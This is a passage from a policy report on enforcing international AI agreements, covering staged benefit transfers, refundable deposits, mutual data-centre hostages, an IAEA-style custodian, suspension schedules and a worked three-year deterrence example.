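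Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. A treaty that long would leave members with more future access to lose than a shorter one would.

| Proposal | Benefit | Form | Who controls withdrawal | What a member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, chip agreement | Advanced chips | Continuing exports | Exporting states | Chips already delivered |
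| Belfield, joint project | Use of shared models | API, or weights held by a licensed operator | The project for an API; the operator and host government for weights | Saved outputs, and perhaps the weights |
| O'Keefe | A choice of access, computing capacity, training and cash | Partly continuing, partly lasting | The other members, through expulsion | Cash, skills and any chips or weights received |
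| Scher and colleagues | Security, and the right to own chips and use permitted AI | Chips in monitored facilities; approvals for training | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Chips, unless other members disable them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Permission to train larger models | Approval after audits | The network of safety institutes | Chips and finished models |
| Stauffacher | Open models, regional computing power, skills | Mostly lasting | Nobody for open models; the managers of a computing centre for its machines | Models and skills |
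| Finke | Other members' restraint | Five-year limit on training | Any member, by leaving | Whatever it prepared before the end |

### Why recipients and providers want different things

Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing the resources for AI development helps countries that want to decide their own future but also raises the risk that dangerous systems will spread.

Many recipients fear that shared access will become another form of dependence. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that countries of the "Global Majority", most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, want control over AI and the ability to build their own AI economies. They fear that the United States will use benefit-sharing to strengthen its dominance. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) similarly describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible" and recommends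 jointly governed infrastructure, binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service.

War can also cut off a service that neither side wants to stop. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Local machines and downloaded models would give such countries some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds the political argument that open models let more countries evaluate and govern AI as well as use it.

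Canada's experience with the CIRUS reactor shows that providers have good reason to be cautious. Handing over model weights is risky even if the recipient's government is trustworthy, because criminals may steal them.

The seriousness of this conflict depends on what recipients need. Stauffacher thinks most countries can get most of the value by adapting open models, at a fraction of the cost of training their own. If so, providers could offer a lot of lasting capacity without giving away their most dangerous systems. Wiaterek and Snoeij are more ambitious and suggest that India, a very large market for American AI companies, could demand the means to develop frontier systems at home, an ability that many of these agreements would restrict.

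A provider's refusal may not stop recipients from getting the technology, because they can look for another provider. O'Keefe expects *Chips for Peace* to compete with Chinese offers of technology that come with fewer conditions, so expelled members would lose less.

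## How could an agreement combine revocable and irrevocable benefits?

Recipients want to keep the benefits they receive, but providers want to be able to withdraw them. An agreement can include both revocable and irrevocable benefits if it specifies when each irrevocable benefit is transferred, what the recipient must do first, and who holds the benefit until then.

The deterrence condition limits how much a provider can safely hand over. Let L be the total loss, in today's money, that a recipient would suffer as punishment for a breach. As before, G is its gain from the breach and p is the chance that it is caught and punished. The breach is unprofitable as long as

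pL > G.

In the running example, G is $10 million and p is one half, so L has to stay above $20 million. With open-ended API access, L is $24 million. A lasting transfer that reduces the loss from a cut-off by more than $4 million therefore removes the deterrent, unless the agreement also reduces G or adds another penalty.

### Lasting transfers for lasting steps

A staged agreement begins with revocable services such as API access and metered compute. The provider makes irrevocable transfers only after inspectors confirm that the recipient has taken a step it cannot easily undo.

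Such a step lowers G, so the provider can accept a lower L. Suppose the recipient dismantles a data centre and would then gain only $7 million by breaking the agreement. L then needs to be only a little over $14 million, so the provider can release lasting benefits that reduce L by almost $10 million. The table lists some possible pairings.

| What the recipient does | How it could go back | What the provider could release |
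|---|---|---|
| Stops a training run | Restarts it within days | Nothing lasting, only API access and metered compute |
| Registers its chips and admits inspectors | Expels the inspectors, who still know where the chips were | Courses for researchers, small models |
| Swaps unlocked chips for chips that need a renewed licence | Buys or smuggles unlocked chips | More licensed chips |
| Dismantles a large data centre | Rebuilds it at full cost | Money, or the weights of a model that is not dangerous |

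Staging works only for steps that inspectors can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until then, a provider should reward steps that people can see directly, such as the removal of chips from a building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes building up inspection gradually. Its chip agreement begins with a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number, then adds records of who holds each chip and random audits, and later adds security features on the chips themselves.

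Research on climate negotiations suggests that the stages should be short. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) found in laboratory experiments and simulations that players cooperated more when they made new commitments more often. A rule like the Paris Agreement's, which requires countries to raise their commitments gradually, did not help. This is consistent with Lockwood and Thomas's theory, in which players who can never reduce their cooperation start low. An AI agreement might therefore review its stages every few months without requiring each step to be larger than the last.

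The weakness of staging is that both sides can reopen the bargain each time a benefit is due. The provider can find fault with a step the recipient has completed, and the recipient can demand more before taking the next one. Delay also makes the reward less believable, as it did when the reactors promised to North Korea fell years behind schedule.

### Deposits that members get back

A deposit can raise L without any extra supply from the provider. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for agreements that no court can enforce. An earlier version of the article, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), sets out the steps:

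1. Each member decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution.
2. If any member has not paid, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody is bound.
3. If every member has paid, each decides whether to make its agreed contribution. The institution refunds those that do and keeps the deposits of those that don't.

Let a be what each unit of contribution costs the member that makes it, b the benefit that each member gets from every unit anyone contributes, and c the agreed contribution. A deposit D makes a member contribute if

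D > (a − b)c.

Suppose ten members each promise restraint that costs them $20 million, and every dollar of restraint benefits each member by 20 cents. If all ten keep their promises, each gains $40 million and pays $20 million, for a net gain of $20 million. A member that cheats alone pays nothing and still gains $36 million from the other nine. Cheating therefore leaves it $16 million better off than complying, so a deposit of $17 million is enough to deter it. The deposit can be smaller than the $20 million cost of restraint because a cheat also loses the $4 million benefit of its own restraint.

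Gerber and Wichardt point out that the institution never has to collect a fine, because it can simply keep money it already holds. They would also let the institution ask each member to prove that it has contributed. A state can prove that it has dismantled a data centre but can hardly prove that it has no secret training project. If the institution caught only half the cheats, the deposit in the example would have to exceed $32 million.

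A member must also be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time, just over $36 million in the example. The two economists suggest dividing a large contribution into steps. A member with $30 million could contribute $10 million against a deposit of just over $8 million, then get the deposit back and reuse it for the second $10 million. Alternatively, the provider could fund the deposit by paying part of each year's benefits into an account that the recipient can access only at the end.

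In laboratory tests, Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, found that the scheme achieved almost all the possible gains from cooperation when everyone had to join. It was far less effective, and in some cases disruptive, when an agreement could start with only some of the players. In an earlier experiment, McEvoy (2008) also found that contributions rose significantly when everyone had to join, but they fell when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves.

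Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable may help. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), Cherry and McEvoy found that such deposits helped players to coordinate, and that refundable deposits remained highly effective when players were unsure how much they would gain from cooperating. However, the laboratory experiment left out the hardest political step, which is confiscating money from a government.

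Requiring everyone to pay also gives every member a veto. Gerber and Wichardt show that nobody paying is also a stable outcome, because one state's payment cannot start the agreement while others hold out. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring deposits only from the few states that can train the most capable models. Smaller states could join later, so they could not stop the agreement from starting.

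### Data centres as mutual hostages

Two states could also secure an agreement by each building a data centre in the other's territory. If one state broke the agreement, the other could close or seize the data centre it hosted. The host would not need a new treaty power to do this, because international law, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes, lets a state exercise jurisdiction over conduct on its territory.

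How well this works depends on whether the host can use the data centre it seizes. Suppose each data centre is worth $100 million to its owner. One state breaks the agreement and seizes the other's data centre on its soil, and the other state does the same in response.

| | Value of the seized data centre to its captor | What the state that broke the agreement loses overall |
|---|---|---|
| The captor can run the machines | $80 million | $20 million |
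| The captor can use only the building, power supply and cooling | $15 million | $85 million |

If both hosts can use the machines they seize, each gains almost as much as it loses, so the data centres deter very little as hostages. A host may also be tempted to seize a usable data centre when nobody has broken a promise, especially if it has nothing of its own abroad. Williamson's advice to offer a hostage that the captor does not want therefore applies to data centres.

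An owner who keeps some essential part of a data centre elsewhere can make it less useful to anyone who seizes it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a study of distributed AI services, says even locally owned hardware may depend on things like remote login services, software updates and whoever holds the encryption keys. A host that seized machines with renewable licences and encrypted weights would not have the licences or the keys, but it could still sell parts of the equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to steal.

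Data centres also lose value as hostages, because new hardware keeps getting cheaper. The owner would have to continually install new machines to maintain the same amount at stake.

A third party may also destroy data centres held as hostages. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, a host cannot guarantee the physical safety of such buildings in any agreement. It also says hosts may gain lasting leverage over American decisions because data centres are expensive to move. If two states hosted each other's machines, both would at least have this leverage.

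States could control an AI jointly instead of holding separate hostages. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress proposal from a research organisation, describes a project in which nine founding states would build very advanced AI together. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. Each state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting the model would require the agreement of two-thirds of them, or six states, so any four could block it.

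These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. But the kill switches also need a voting rule, because otherwise any one of the nine leaders could shut the project down without good reason.

Forethought also proposes benefits for countries that stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models. They would get cheap, restricted API access and a share of 10 per cent of the project's equity. If the project could cancel a country's shares after a breach, those shares would work like a deposit whose value grows with the project's success.

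### A neutral custodian

A neutral body could hold deposits, licence keys, model weights or spare computing power, and release them according to fixed rules. The closest precedent is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, the material that most power reactors use as fuel. It opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 to supply states that lose their usual source.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. That is about one full load for a large reactor. A state has to meet several conditions before it can buy any:

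- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, and it cannot get uranium from the market or another government.
- It has an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material.
- The agency's 35-member Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections in that state.

The head of the IAEA decides whether a request meets these criteria, and the buyer pays the market price. The agency uses the money to replace the uranium, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Donors initially pledged $150 million to set up the bank and cover its estimated running costs until 2036.

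Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that these rules make supply more dependable because a third party applies known criteria. A rival could still try to block a purchase with a false accusation, but a majority of the board could reject the accusation. The rules penalize a state that breaks its inspection agreement by barring it from the bank, and they assure a state that complies of a source its former supplier does not control.

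The bank would not have helped India keep Tarapur supplied, because India refused full inspections. A custodian protects only states that accept its conditions.

*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports that nobody had yet requested uranium from the bank, according to its Kazakh operator. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from using fuel for political pressure, or the ordinary market may have worked well. The bank is good evidence that states can agree on a custodian, pay for it and stock it, but we still don't know how it would behave in a serious dispute with a powerful supplier.

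Even a custodian that owns its stock needs other states' cooperation. Kazakhstan's laws govern safety at the site, and the IAEA had to reach transit agreements with China and Russia to move uranium in and out. Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia. The IAEA decides when a state may buy from it, but Russia has to hand over the material.

A bank of AI chips would be harder to run than a bank of uranium. Chips lose value in storage, and the bank would need electricity and engineers to use them. Cloud companies could instead promise to provide a set amount of computing power when the custodian asks. An IAEA document on fuel supply describes a similar "virtual" reserve, which consists of governments' promises rather than uranium.

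The size of the reserve would depend on how many members might need it at once. If ten members use equal amounts of computing power, a reserve equal to a tenth of their total use could replace one member's supply. That reserve would not be enough after an order like the one in June 2026, which cut off users in every country on the same day.

A British proposal for nuclear fuel addresses that danger more directly. Under this "enrichment bond", the supplier's government promises in advance to issue export licences if the IAEA certifies that the recipient has met its obligations. A similar promise for AI would bind the government that could order a company to stop, as well as the company itself. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a government for breaking such a promise. But the government could be accused of acting for purely political reasons.

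Many developing countries were wary of the fuel schemes because they feared losing the right to enrich uranium. The fuel bank therefore does not require its customers to give up enrichment. An AI agreement would limit its members' own AI development, so it would probably meet stronger resistance and have to offer more.

A custodian can also hold what a recipient gives up. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan was willing to store Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal. A member of an AI agreement could similarly store its unlocked chips abroad and recover them if the provider broke its promises. This would make the concession safer for the member but easier to reverse, so the provider should not permanently transfer something equally valuable in return. The member would also want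 the exchange to finish quickly, because its chips would age in storage.

### Rules for suspending a member

A suspension rule has to deter a breach, but it should also give a state that has broken the agreement a reason to stop. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) draws this distinction for the climate treaty's penalties, which were explicitly meant to restore compliance. An AI agreement could publish a schedule like this one:

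| Stage | What triggers it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Inspectors report a suspected breach | Large training jobs, bulk collection of outputs, new lasting transfers | Ordinary use for 30 days |
| Partial cut | The member refuses to answer or admit inspectors | A quarter of its usual allowance | The rest of its allowance |
| Full suspension | An independent panel confirms a serious breach | All ordinary access; the member forfeits its deposit | Protected accounts, up to their past level of use |
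| Return | Inspectors confirm that the breach has ended, and the member pays a new deposit | Nothing more | Access, restored over several months |

The immediate limit on bulk use matters because a member that expected to lose access could otherwise spend the notice period distilling the model. A provider might still need to cut off access at once to stop a cyberattack in progress. It could then ask the panel to confirm or reverse the decision within a few days.

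A small cut in access may reduce the benefit by less than its size suggests, because a ministry will drop its least useful requests first. If the least useful quarter of its requests produces a tenth of the total value, a 25 per cent cut removes only 10 per cent of the benefit. The provider should base its cuts on the value of the lost work, or make them larger than first seems necessary.

Exemptions for hospitals also reduce the penalty. In the running example, permanent loss of access brings an expected loss of $12 million. If protected users account for 10 per cent of the value of access, the expected loss falls to $10.8 million, which still exceeds the $10 million gain from a breach. At 20 per cent it falls to $9.6 million, and the breach becomes profitable. The agreement could add a deposit to cover the difference. Capping protected accounts at their past use would stop a government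 from sending its other work through them.

Hospitals also need protection when authorities shut down data centres. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V chip consolidation*, a commentary on one draft AI treaty, says authorities could probably do this without much collateral damage. That depends on what else the machines are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI work in separate data centres so that enforcement does not affect other computing, and estimates that this is feasible within one or two years. A hospital's records would then stay online during a shutdown, but its AI services would have to run elsewhere.

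Letting a suspended state regain access makes the penalty lighter. If the recipient in the running example could return after two years without access, it would lose $8.6 million in today's money, and its expected loss would be $4.3 million. Making the breach unprofitable would also require confiscating something worth more than $14.2 million, such as a deposit, when access was suspended. Permanent exclusion would deter more at first, but a state that could never return would have no reason to end its breach.

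### An illustration over three years

The following package for an imaginary member shows how access, a deposit and a lasting transfer can support one another. The figures are invented, and those for access, the free substitute, the discount factor and the chance of punishment come from the running example. The member would gain $10 million by breaching the agreement, whichever year it did so.

The agreement lasts three years. At the start, the member pays a deposit of $17 million to a neutral custodian, and the deposit earns no interest. Inspectors report at the end of each year. If they find a breach, the member loses its deposit and all later access. If they have found none by the end of year three, the member receives its deposit back and the weights of the provider's newest permitted model.

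The copy loses 30 per cent of its value each year without updates. It is worth $6 million more than the free model in the first year after delivery, $3 million more in the second and $0.9 million more in the third. These gains are worth about $9 million on the day the member receives the copy. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, in today's money at the start of each year.

| What a punished breach costs the member | Breach in year 1 | Breach in year 2 | Breach in year 3 |
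|---|---|---|---|
| Later access | 8.64 | 4.80 | 0 |
| Weights due at the end | 4.61 | 5.76 | 7.20 |
| Deposit due at the end | 8.70 | 10.88 | 13.60 |
| Total, L | 21.95 | 21.44 | 20.80 |
| **Expected penalty, weights delivered at the end of year 3** | **10.98** | **10.72** | **10.40** |
| **Expected penalty, weights delivered at the start of year 1** | **7.18** | **7.48** | **6.80** |

With delivery in year three, the expected penalty stays above $10 million throughout, so the member complies. Losing access would cost the member less each year, but losing the deposit and the weights would cost it more as their delivery date approaches.

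If the member instead receives the weights at the start of year one, a breach is profitable in every year. The member can no longer lose the weights by breaching, and it can use its copy if the provider ends API access. The copy would be worth $7 million in year two and $4.9 million in year three, so losing access after a breach in year one would cost the member only $5.7 million instead of $8.6 million. The deposit would have to rise from $17 million to more than $28 million to deter a breach in all three years.

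The member may also prefer the later delivery if it trusts the custodian. By year four, a copy from year one would be worth less than the free model, while a copy of the newest model would remain useful for three more years. Because copies become outdated, the provider would have to replace the one held by the custodian whenever it released a new permitted version.

The custodian can also protect the member from hold-up. If the provider ended access without cause after the first year, the member would lose access and weights then worth $16.6 million. But if the rules required the custodian to release the current weights and return the deposit immediately, the member would be only about $1.4 million worse off. The provider would have given up its model early and gained little from the threat.

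Even occasional errors in the final inspection can stop this package from deterring a breach. If the inspection has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly condemning an honest member, a breach in year three adds only 48 percentage points to the chance of punishment. The expected penalty then drops to $9.98 million, just below the gain from the breach.

A deposit of $20 million would provide a better margin, but locking it up for three years would cost the member $9.8 million. The package would then be worth $9.5 million to the member, less than the $10 million it could gain by staying outside and training the forbidden model. If the custodian paid 5 per cent interest, the package would be worth $11.1 million and the member would have a reason to join, even without counting what it gains from other members' restraint.

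If the parties want the member's restraint to continue into a fourth year, they have to agree on a new deposit and new benefits before the custodian releases the old ones.
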